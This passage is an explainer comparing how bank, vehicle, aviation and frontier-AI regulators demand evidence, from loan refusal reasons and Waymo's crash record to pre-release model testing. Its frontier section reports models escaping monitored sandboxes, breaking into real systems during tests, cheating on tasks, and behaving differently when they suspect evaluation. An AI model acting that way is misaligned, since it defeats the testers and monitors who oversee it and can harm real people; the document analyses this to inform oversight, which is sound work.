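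This duty is binding law, unlike the April guidance. A refused applicant can sue a lender that breaks the Act. Neither the Act nor the regulation has an exception for complicated models, as the CFPB said in a 2022 circular. New leaders can easily withdraw circulars, and the bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025, but the duty comes from the statute. The OCC's November framework did not change the duty either. Morrison Foerster reports the OCC's position that AI does not alter a bank's underlying legal obligations, even if it makes outcomes harder to explain.

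Accuracy statistics cannot satisfy this duty because they describe a group, while the notice concerns one person. An applicant who is told only that the model is right 95 percent of the time can't tell whether the bank has confused her with somebody else, so she can't correct the mistake. She also doesn't learn what to change before she applies again, or whether the bank relied on something the law forbids, such as her religion.

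A bank can meet the demand for validation and fail the demand for reasons, or the reverse. A lender that refuses everyone whose car is more than ten years old can give a truthful reason for every refusal, although the rule may be useless for predicting who repays. A model that predicts repayment very well may produce refusals that nobody at the bank can explain.

### One refused loan under both demands

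Suppose a woman applies for a loan, and the bank uses a conventional scorecard that awards points for four factors. The pass mark is 200, and she scores 151. To find the main reasons for denying her the loan, the bank can compare her points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, a method described in the official commentary on Regulation B.

| Factor | Her points | Average for those who just passed | Shortfall |
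|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Repayment history | 78 | 80 | 2 |
| Card balances relative to limits | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Time in current job | 15 | 35 | 20 |
| Income relative to loan payments | 38 | 40 | 2 |
| Total | 151 | 205 | 54 |

The notice should name her card balances and her time in her current job. It does not have to explain why a short time in a job counts against her, but the bank must not leave out a principal reason because it looks odd or embarrassing.

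The bank's validators ask whether a score of 151 really indicates a high risk of default. For people who received loans, they can compare the model's predictions with actual repayment. If borrowers who scored between 200 and 220 defaulted about as often as the model predicted, that supports the model in that range. Outcomes analysis is weakest for applicants who receive refusal notices, because the bank never learns whether they would have repaid. Since the bank refuses people who score around 151, there may be hardly any outcomes to check at that score. Validators can look at loans made when the pass mark was lower, or at how refused applicants repaid other lenders, but both are substitutes for the missing outcomes.

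Suppose the bank now adds a general-purpose model. In a cautious design, the language model only reads her documents, and the scorecard still decides. The reasons again come from the table, but they are only as reliable as the figures in it. If the model misreads "5 years" in her job as "5 months", the notice will correctly report the factor the scorecard used, but the figure behind it will be wrong. She can at least see that something is wrong and complain, so giving reasons can catch an error that average accuracy would hide.

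In a bolder design, the language model reads everything and recommends a refusal itself. The bank could ask the model why, but language models can give plausible explanations that omit whatever changed the output, so the answer alone is poor evidence for the notice. A better test is to change one fact in the application and run both versions many times, because the output may vary. If the model recommends refusal in 90 of 100 runs when the applicant has been in her job for five months, but in only 20 of 100 when she has been there for five years, her time in the job clearly mattered.

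Even with this test, it is hard to say which of two facts was the principal reason if they matter only in combination. The bank would also have to repeat the test after each update to the model, and the examiner would want to see how the bank decided that the process was reliable enough to use. For now, a bank can meet both demands much more easily if it keeps the final decision in a scorecard.

### Several authorities over one bank

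The bank that refused this loan might answer to the OCC for the soundness of its lending and, if it has more than $10 billion in assets, to the CFPB for the refusal notice. Smaller banks' usual supervisors check their compliance with consumer law. The Federal Reserve supervises the parent company of the bank that refused the loan. If the same group has an investment-advice firm that uses the model to draft recommendations, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can examine that firm's policies and records too. According to *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* (Shaw, 2026), few firms have clear policies on human oversight of AI or on how vendors should handle cybersecurity.

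State authorities also supervise about 79 percent of US banks, by Pape's figure, though state-chartered banks hold only about 34 percent of the industry's assets, according to the Conference of State Bank Supervisors' *2024 Annual Report*. States license nonbank lenders too, including mortgage companies that made 59 percent of US mortgage loans by value in 2024. The April guidance is addressed to banks, but the duty to give reasons also applies to these lenders because it depends on the credit decision, not the type of firm.

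Most of these demands accumulate without conflicting. A validation report, a refusal notice and an adviser's compliance policy are different documents, and a bank can produce all of them. Joint guidance reduces the repetition by letting a bank prepare one validation file that suits the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC. The agencies can also agree to omit something together, as they did with generative AI. Neither the CFPB nor the SEC is a party to the April guidance, and the November framework came from the OCC alone. Two banks that use the same model in the same way may therefore face different questions because one has a national charter and the other a state charter. (EU and UK supervisors have arrangements of their own.)

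Joint guidance also leaves each bank to investigate the same vendor separately. Banks cannot freely share what examiners have told them, because those findings are confidential. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), a paper on vendor risk management, discusses this obstacle and urges regulators to support common standards and certification. It also considers the Bank Service Company Act, which lets federal agencies examine some of the services that outside companies perform for banks. Whether the Act covers a model's developer would depend on what the developer does for the bank. Regulators are already reviewing vendor supervision. The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) list proposed guidance on third-party risk and an interagency statement on the supervision of certain services, both from September 11, 2026.

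## Design rules and driving records in transport

A US carmaker can usually introduce a new design without asking its regulator, as a bank can with a new lending model. But an aircraft maker has to convince the authorities that a design is safe before an airline may carry passengers in it, partly by showing them how its engineers developed the software.

### Carmakers certify their own vehicles

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which set requirements for equipment such as brakes, lamps and airbags. Each manufacturer certifies that its vehicles comply. NHTSA checks afterward by testing cars already on sale and investigating complaints. Manufacturers must recall vehicles that have a safety defect, even if they meet every standard. Since 2021, NHTSA has also required companies to report crashes involving automated driving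 systems.

On September 3, 2026, Tesla put a small number of its Cybercab robotaxis into commercial service in Austin, Texas. Tesla had certified the cars itself, and NHTSA began examining the data behind that certification the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency wants to know how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards do not apply to a car without a permanent brake pedal, steering wheel or mirrors. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had petitioned NHTSA first and received approval in July, as Stan (2026) reports in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*. The route each company took therefore partly determined how much NHTSA saw in advance.

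None of these standards tests whether a car can drive, because they were written for cars with a state-licensed human driver. NHTSA now plans to set minimum standards of competence for automated driving and is preparing an early request for comments on them, according to *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026). The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants tests objective enough that a manufacturer "can know with certainty" whether a vehicle passes, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Officials hope to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

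### Aircraft makers need approval first

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approve the design of an airliner before it enters service. The maker works out what could fail and ranks each failure by its worst effect. A failure that would probably destroy the aircraft counts as catastrophic. Such a failure must be "extremely improbable", which regulators take to mean about one occurrence in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it.

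Aviation authorities require more discipline in writing software when its failure would be more serious. They do not ask for a failure rate for the code, because a programming error is either there or not, unlike wear in a bearing, which engineers can measure as a rate. Under DO-178C, an industry standard that the FAA and EASA both accept, developers of the most critical software must link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and must be able to trace the code back to a requirement. For example, an auditor can trace the requirement that thrust reversers stay shut in flight to particular lines of code. Code with no matching requirement is suspect because it may do something nobody wanted.

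A trained neural network breaks this chain because its behavior depends on thousands or billions of numbers set during training, and no engineer can identify which of them keep the reversers shut.

Approval in advance can also go wrong. Boeing's 737 MAX had a flight-control function called MCAS. Boeing judged that a false activation of MCAS would be less than catastrophic, so it let the function depend on one sensor at a time. The FAA, which had left much of the checking to Boeing's own staff, certified the aircraft. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

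### How much a clean record proves

Regulators could try to avoid questions about design by simply counting failures. A short piece of arithmetic shows how far that can go.

If a system fails with probability p on each use, the chance of no failures in n independent uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n uses without a failure, we can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any p that makes this chance less than 5 percent. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

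| Failure rate to rule out | Clean record needed |
|---|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 uses | 3,000 uses |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| 1 catastrophic failure per billion flight hours | 3 billion flight hours |

A company can run 3,000 tests of a chatbot in an afternoon. The figure for road deaths comes from a 2016 calculation by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock at the research organization RAND, based on the US death rate at the time. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the distance, roughly 275 million miles. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years to reach the aviation figure of 3 billion hours.

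A clean record of that length shows only that the true rate is probably no worse than the target. Showing that the system is better than a human driver takes much more driving. A single failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7.

The rule also depends on assumptions that are easily violated. The trials must be independent, so 3,000 rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than 3,000 different questions. The trials must also resemble real use, and someone must notice every failure. Most importantly, the system must not change during the count. A company that updates its software every month must, strictly speaking, restart the count with each update, unless it can argue that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. That argument needs evidence about the design or from other tests, which the count was supposed to replace.

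Aircraft designers achieve failure rates of one in a billion hours by combining parts whose failure rates they can measure. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But two copies of one trained model are not independent, since both will probably misread the same odd image in the same way. Adding a second copy therefore does very little about mistakes the model has learned, although it does protect against a computer failure.

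### Waymo's driving record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82 percent lower than the rate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The rate of crashes that caused a serious injury or a death was 95 percent lower.

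Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires. The human crash rate comes from police records for the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways, and is weighted toward the districts where its cars drive most. Both figures include crashes that someone else caused. NHTSA estimates that police never learn of about 32 percent of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate to compensate. Without this adjustment, the human rate falls to about 2.6, and Waymo's cars still have about 74 percent fewer injury crashes.

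This is a company's analysis of its own product, although outsiders can download the data and the method has been peer-reviewed. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, which examined about 50 million driverless miles. Its researchers first had to discard most of the 736 crashes that robotaxi companies had reported, because they judged that only 22 percent were serious enough to have reached police records if people had been driving. Including the rest would have made the robotaxis look far worse than they were.

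There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than the average driver on the same streets. But this comparison is not very demanding, because the human figures include people who were drunk, texting or driving old cars. Waymo has compared its software with an alert, sober driver in simulated conflicts, but nobody records how many miles such drivers cover, so it cannot calculate a crash rate for them.

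The figures also combine every software release since the service began. Waymo correctly points out that splitting the miles by release would leave too few in each group for firm conclusions. But combining them means a recent release could be worse than earlier ones for some time before the total showed it.

Conclusions about deaths are even harder to draw. Waymo has now driven almost exactly the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, but that calculation assumed no deaths and an unchanging system. At the death rate RAND used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over Waymo's mileage, and chance can hide a large difference when numbers are that small. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles for a result on deaths alone. It also has too few freeway miles, so its comparison covers only surface streets.

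### State and federal action over the same fault

The missing freeway data became important in November 2026, when the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three of Waymo's cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. The DMV cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones. Waymo replied that the incidents near the Highway 101 site had caused no collisions or injuries.

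The state order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped its freeway rides everywhere, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It was the second such halt of the year. The order lasts until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

Nine days after the ban took effect, Waymo announced two federal recalls, one for driving into closed freeway lanes and the other for mishandling manual traffic control. The recalls cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), and one still had no fix at the end of November. The company can carry out this kind of recall by sending out new software, without bringing the cars to a garage.

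NHTSA has authority over the vehicle and its equipment, while states license and register vehicles and enforce traffic law. The federal strategy on automated vehicles of September 2026 keeps that division, as Fischer explains. The DMV had to decide whether Waymo should keep driving on one kind of road, and a few incidents were enough evidence. It did not have to find the fault in the software or show that Waymo's cars crash more than other cars. A federal recall concerns a defect in the vehicle, so it applies wherever the vehicle goes, and the company has to provide a remedy.

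According to the federal strategy, a traffic violation that matters to a state may also be evidence of a defect for NHTSA, so both authorities can use the same video of a robotaxi in a closed lane. Their demands do not conflict. If NHTSA accepted Waymo's fix and California did not, the cars would stay off California's freeways without breaking any federal rule.

Waymo's 82 percent figure could not have settled the matter for either authority, because it excludes freeways and counts only crashes. A car that drives into a work zone without hitting anyone adds nothing to the total, even though it endangers the crew working there.

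The school-bus recall shows how hard it can be to tell whether a software fix has worked. In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses, according to Wilson's *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (2026). On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the fix. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date when Waymo said the new software was fully in place, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The fix was clearly incomplete, but this doesn't prove it was useless, because Waymo's fleet also grew after that date.

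### The safety case in the UN rules

In the European Union, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. This system, known as type approval, works well for a headlamp, which a laboratory can test in a day. Automated driving is harder to approve because no list of tests covers everything a car may meet on the road.

In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. Their main instrument is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's account of the draft, describes the safety case as claims, arguments and evidence intended to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

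To address the fault that stopped Waymo in a safety case, the manufacturer might first state where the car will operate, such as freeways in dry weather at up to 65 miles an hour, and then claim that the car will not enter a closed lane. As evidence, it might offer simulations of several thousand layouts of cones and barriers, trials on a closed track, and supervised driving past real work zones. The manufacturer has to explain why this evidence is enough, including why the simulated layouts resemble what road crews put out. It should also state its assumptions, for example that crews place at least some cones before they close a lane. If a car later drives into a closure with no cones, anyone reading the safety case can see which assumption failed and which other claims depended on it.

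A safety case can combine kinds of evidence that no single test could, and a manufacturer can use one to justify an update without driving hundreds of millions of miles again. AI laboratories have borrowed the method for frontier models.

But the company writes the argument, and its engineers already believe the product is safe. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people who wrote it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left many of the hazards unresolved. They missed the danger that probably caused the fire.

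The UN rules are meant to limit this problem. Manufacturers need an audited safety management system and must show that their simulations are credible. Authorities can demand more tests. After release, the company must monitor its vehicles and report safety problems, and each vehicle must record safety data. The system must also drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). That standard is stricter than the average driver used in Waymo's figures, but it is also vaguer, because nobody has measured how well a competent human drives.

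The forum adopted the same requirements under two treaties, the 1958 and 1998 agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, they form UN Regulation No. 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A vehicle approved by one member of that agreement can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition. UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but the secretary of the group that drafted them gave the date as January 2027 in an Agence France-Presse report carried by CTV News.

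The UN text does not automatically change US law, and Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy it into its regulations. One obstacle is that federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, whereas a reviewer has to judge whether the argument in a safety case is convincing. Morrison wants a test that a manufacturer can be certain of passing. Such a test is fairer to the manufacturer and easier to enforce, but a car can pass it and still fail in a situation that the test's designers did not anticipate. A company that sells in both markets may end up preparing both a safety case and test results.

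### Plans for machine learning in aircraft

Aviation regulators have been slower to allow trained models in critical functions, mainly because developers cannot trace a requirement to particular numbers in a network as they can to lines of code. EASA has proposed an alternative called "learning assurance", in which developers would trace requirements to the data and the training process. For a camera system that recognizes runways, they would specify the conditions it must handle, such as low sun or wet tarmac, and show that the training and test images cover them. They would also have to show that the model still performs well on images it has not seen.

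EASA set out this approach in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. The paper sorts applications into three levels by how much they take over from people: those that assist a pilot, those that work with a pilot as a team, and those that act with little or no human oversight. The guidance in the second issue covers only the first two levels, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. In November 2025 EASA published its first proposal for turning the guidance into regulatory material, which was open for consultation until February 2026. It planned a further proposal to apply the general provisions to particular parts of aviation, such as aircraft design and air traffic control.

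The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, is a plan and imposes no requirements. The FAA intends to begin with simpler, lower-risk uses. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed when it enters service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The distinction matters because evidence about a fixed system continues to apply to it, which is also why the 3/n rule assumes that the system does not change.

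The roadmap also warns against treating AI as if it were a person. The FAA wants responsibility to stay with the people who design and use a system, and does not want anyone to certify software by analogy with a pilot. The FDA's device center took almost the opposite approach when it borrowed from medical training. NHTSA's planned tests of "behavioral competencies" fall in between, because they resemble a driving test but would have fixed pass marks.

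Two industry groups, SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, have also been working together for several years on a standard for machine learning in aircraft. Regulators could later accept it as they accept DO-178C.

### General-purpose models in vehicles and aircraft

Most systems that steer a car are built only for driving. Their developers train them on driving data, and they cannot do unrelated tasks such as answering questions about a mortgage. Some companies call such a system a "foundation model", but it is not a general-purpose model in the FDA's sense.

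General-purpose models are used in cars mainly as assistants. Volkswagen, Mercedes-Benz and Tesla have offered language models that answer spoken questions. No federal vehicle standard tests what an assistant tells a driver, although NHTSA could act if an assistant distracted drivers badly enough to amount to a safety defect. An assistant that could also change lanes on request would be different, because its mistakes would affect how the car drives.

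The boundary between driving systems and general-purpose models is less clear than it was. In December 2025 Waymo described a driving system that includes a vision-language model for unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead. Waymo trained this component using Google's general-purpose model Gemini, then adapted it with its own driving data. The result is still a driving system, and a later update to Gemini should not change the cars until Waymo trains and releases a new version. Waymo therefore controls when its product changes, while a device maker that calls a developer's model over the internet may not.

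No general-purpose model flies a passenger aircraft, but airlines and manufacturers can use language models on the ground, for instance to search maintenance manuals. A mechanic who gets a wrong torque setting from such a search could still endanger a flight. The safeguard is the ordinary rule that mechanics work from the approved manual and sign for their work.

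## Capability and safeguard tests of frontier models

Medical, financial and transport regulators usually start with a product's intended use. AI developers and some governments collect a newer kind of evidence by testing frontier models before anyone has chosen a use for them. Testers examine whether a model could help someone carry out a serious attack or could escape its developer's control, and whether its safeguards work, rather than how well it does a particular job. A model that could help an amateur make a nerve agent would worry them even if it were also excellent at diagnosing disease.

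### What testers measure

Testers often begin with the safeguards switched off, because an attacker may find a way around them. They might ask the model to correct a laboratory procedure that could help someone make a biological weapon, or put the model in a copy of a company's network and see how far it can break in.

Other tests keep the safeguards on. Testers look for a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets the model to give forbidden help, and measure how much effort it takes to find one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, once needed only minutes to find a jailbreak that worked on almost any request, but needed several hours one model generation later. That is real progress, although several hours is not long for a determined attacker.

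AISI also tests whether models can escape control. It told several models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, while a program monitored their actions. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which Mythos refused to try, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version without its safeguards.

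Unlike Waymo's crash figures, these numbers are not accident rates. To estimate risk from the 16 percent figure, we would need to know how often a deployed model would try to escape, how strong its actual sandbox was, and what it would do once outside.

### Access before release in the United States

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models and cybersecurity. According to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the order requires federal agencies to develop classified tests of hacking ability and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

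Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026), a policy institute, describes the action as a ban on foreigners using one of them, Claude Fable 5. Americans lost access too, perhaps because a company cannot easily tell which users are foreign nationals. The models returned on July 1. In the meantime, OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 models to organizations the government had vetted. OpenAI said this should not "become the long-term default", according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026).

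In *The Many Open Questions*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. The order compels nobody, but a developer that has just seen the government take a rival's best products off the market is unlikely to feel free to decline an invitation to submit its next model.

The government rejects this description. The law firm King & Spalding reports that the White House denied overseeing AI models, saying that doing so would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". The order also could not have created a licensing system, according to the law and policy journal Just Security, because it cites no statute that would permit one. But export-control law already exists, and in June the government used it against particular products. A company may therefore be unable to sell a model without the government's consent, even though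 no general law requires a license.

The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner lists basic questions that remain open, including which models the framework covers and whether participating developers may still share models with other governments. AISI depends on such sharing, as does the European Commission, which had confirmed an agreement on access to Anthropic's Mythos model the day before Trump signed the order, PPC Land reports. The secrecy also makes the results less useful within the United States, because a bank examiner who learns that a model has been through federal review does not know what the review required.

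### Duties in the EU and the states

The EU's AI Act treats the most capable general-purpose models as posing "systemic risk", and presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model (including by attacking its safeguards), assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The Commission oversees these models, while national authorities oversee most uses of AI. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

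Developers that sign the safety chapter of a voluntary code of practice must examine the risks of mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They also send the Commission a report explaining why they consider the model's risks acceptable.

California's law on frontier models took effect in January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish their approach to catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that one incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a model. The law sets no pass mark, and the state does not approve the model. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its new oversight office will be part of the state's Department of Financial Services, so an agency that supervises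 banks will also receive reports about frontier models. Congress may override parts of these laws. The law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft in June that would temporarily displace certain state AI laws.

Each of these regimes sets deadlines for reporting incidents.

| Rule | Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---:|
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
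| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York, from 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours |

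A deadline is of little use until the developer notices the incident, which can take months. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real companies' systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case, from January, that the first search had missed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

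AISI also had an incident in which models it was testing acted against real people. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its testing around the end of September, after tightening internet access and starting to monitor tests as they ran. Testing for dangerous abilities is itself somewhat dangerous, which is one reason not to have every regulator repeat it. At a panel on these failures, Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI argued that voluntary reports had proved insufficient and called for mandatory reporting, with powers to investigate.

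### What laboratories supply

When a laboratory releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a long document that describes the model and its test results. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews Anthropic's card of November 2026. The card covers biological threats, hacking, safeguards, and resistance to malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads. It also includes findings on the model's abilities from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The card is not a good source for the error rate of a particular medical device.

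A system card mostly reports results, while a safety case uses them to argue for a conclusion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is structured like a safety case, with a series of numbered claims. One claim is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected harmful tendencies that show up across many situations. Anthropic supports it with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training, the training these models received, and tests of their behavior. Anthropic concludes from two of them only that such tendencies are "somewhat unlikely".

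Several modest arguments can support a confident conclusion if they are unlikely to fail together. Aircraft designers use the same reasoning when they multiply the failure rates of independent channels, and in both cases a shared cause of failure undermines it. If models behave well because they recognize tests, both the test results and some of the experience with earlier models become less reassuring. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, saying that test awareness may be more common than it believes. It gives no failure rate to compare with aviation's one in a billion, and it is hard to see how one could be honestly estimated.

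OpenAI has also adopted safety cases, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It paused training and testing of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI now requires a review before its own staff can use a research model, and another before release. Product regulators rarely see a model at the time of the first review, when there is no product yet.

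In autumn 2026, laboratories also began to let outside assessors work inside their companies. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like an employee's and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

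METR is only partly comparable to a bank examiner. It needs Anthropic's agreement to inspect the company, whereas an examiner can inspect a bank without its consent. However, METR can tell the public what it found, while an examiner's findings stay confidential. Redactions may remove the technical details that a device maker or a bank would need, but not necessarily METR's overall judgment.

Federal policy encourages such arrangements but does not require them. On September 29, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

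### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to make much of this compulsory. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law on frontier developers with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may be used to build better AI, and some control over the pace of the frontier as a whole. Under this law, the government could block risky training, and a laboratory would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then get ahead.

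*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). The phrase usually means that a regulator has come to serve the industry it oversees, but critics of AI laws often use it for rules that big companies can afford and that keep smaller rivals out.

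The charge of self-interest has some merit, because Anthropic already does some of what the law would require and its competitors would have more to change. Karpf (2026), writing about Amodei's September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race Amodei wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. But the waiting period does not support the charge well, because it would bind the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and give everyone else time to catch up. Audits and risk assessments are a more plausible barrier to competitors, depending on whether a law exempts small developers, as California's largely does through revenue and computing thresholds. Amodei's motives do not determine whether the evidence would be useful.

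### Models that recognize tests

The main weakness of the evidence in system cards and safety cases is that a language model can learn to detect tests and behave differently during them, without anyone programming it to. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to do something similar. US regulators revealed in 2015 that the cars detected emissions tests and polluted less until the test was over.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test before release, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96 percent of runs. The figure counts the runs in which the model raised the possibility in its written reasoning. It does not measure how often the model decided that it was being tested, or how often it then behaved differently. We would also need the same figure for ordinary use, because if the model is just as suspicious when it works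 for real customers, its behavior in tests may still be typical. The 96 percent result does mean that testers can't assume the model believed their scenario was real, so they have to find out whether its suspicion affected its behavior.

Experiments suggest that a model's behavior in a safety test depends on what it is told the test is for. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests, whereas Volkswagen's cars did better in emissions tests than on the road. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose improved its results substantially, and telling it a false purpose made them worse.

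In a smaller experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating, and it cheated in 34 percent of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behavior, it cheated in only 7 percent. peralice calls the work tentative. The result fits what Hsu and Arnesen found, despite first appearances, because the added line revealed the purpose of the test as well as its existence.

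Test awareness weakens clean results more than findings of danger, because a model may hide an ability but cannot fake a successful break-in. Clean results therefore need more support, while a finding that a model is dangerous remains good evidence. Bad behavior is also good evidence, even if the model says it believed that nothing was real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people.

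A figure below 96 percent would not necessarily be good news, because models are getting better at reasoning without writing it down. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can, without writing out any steps, solve problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. A future model might recognize a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

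Regulators caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests after researchers measured its cars' emissions on ordinary roads. OpenAI has similarly begun to compare how its models behave in tests and in real use. An outside tester who sees a model only before release cannot make that comparison, but an assessor inside the laboratory could, if the agreed scope includes records of the model's behavior in real use.

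## Where the demands conflict for a single model

Larch is a hypothetical general-purpose model. A software firm builds it into an app that reads diabetic patients' messages and glucose readings and suggests changes to their basal insulin. A bank uses it to read loan applications and recommend refusals. A carmaker uses it to run a voice assistant that can change lanes when the driver asks. Before each release, government testers try to get Larch to break into computer networks.

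The table puts the five questions about evidence to each of these regimes, mainly as they stand in the United States.

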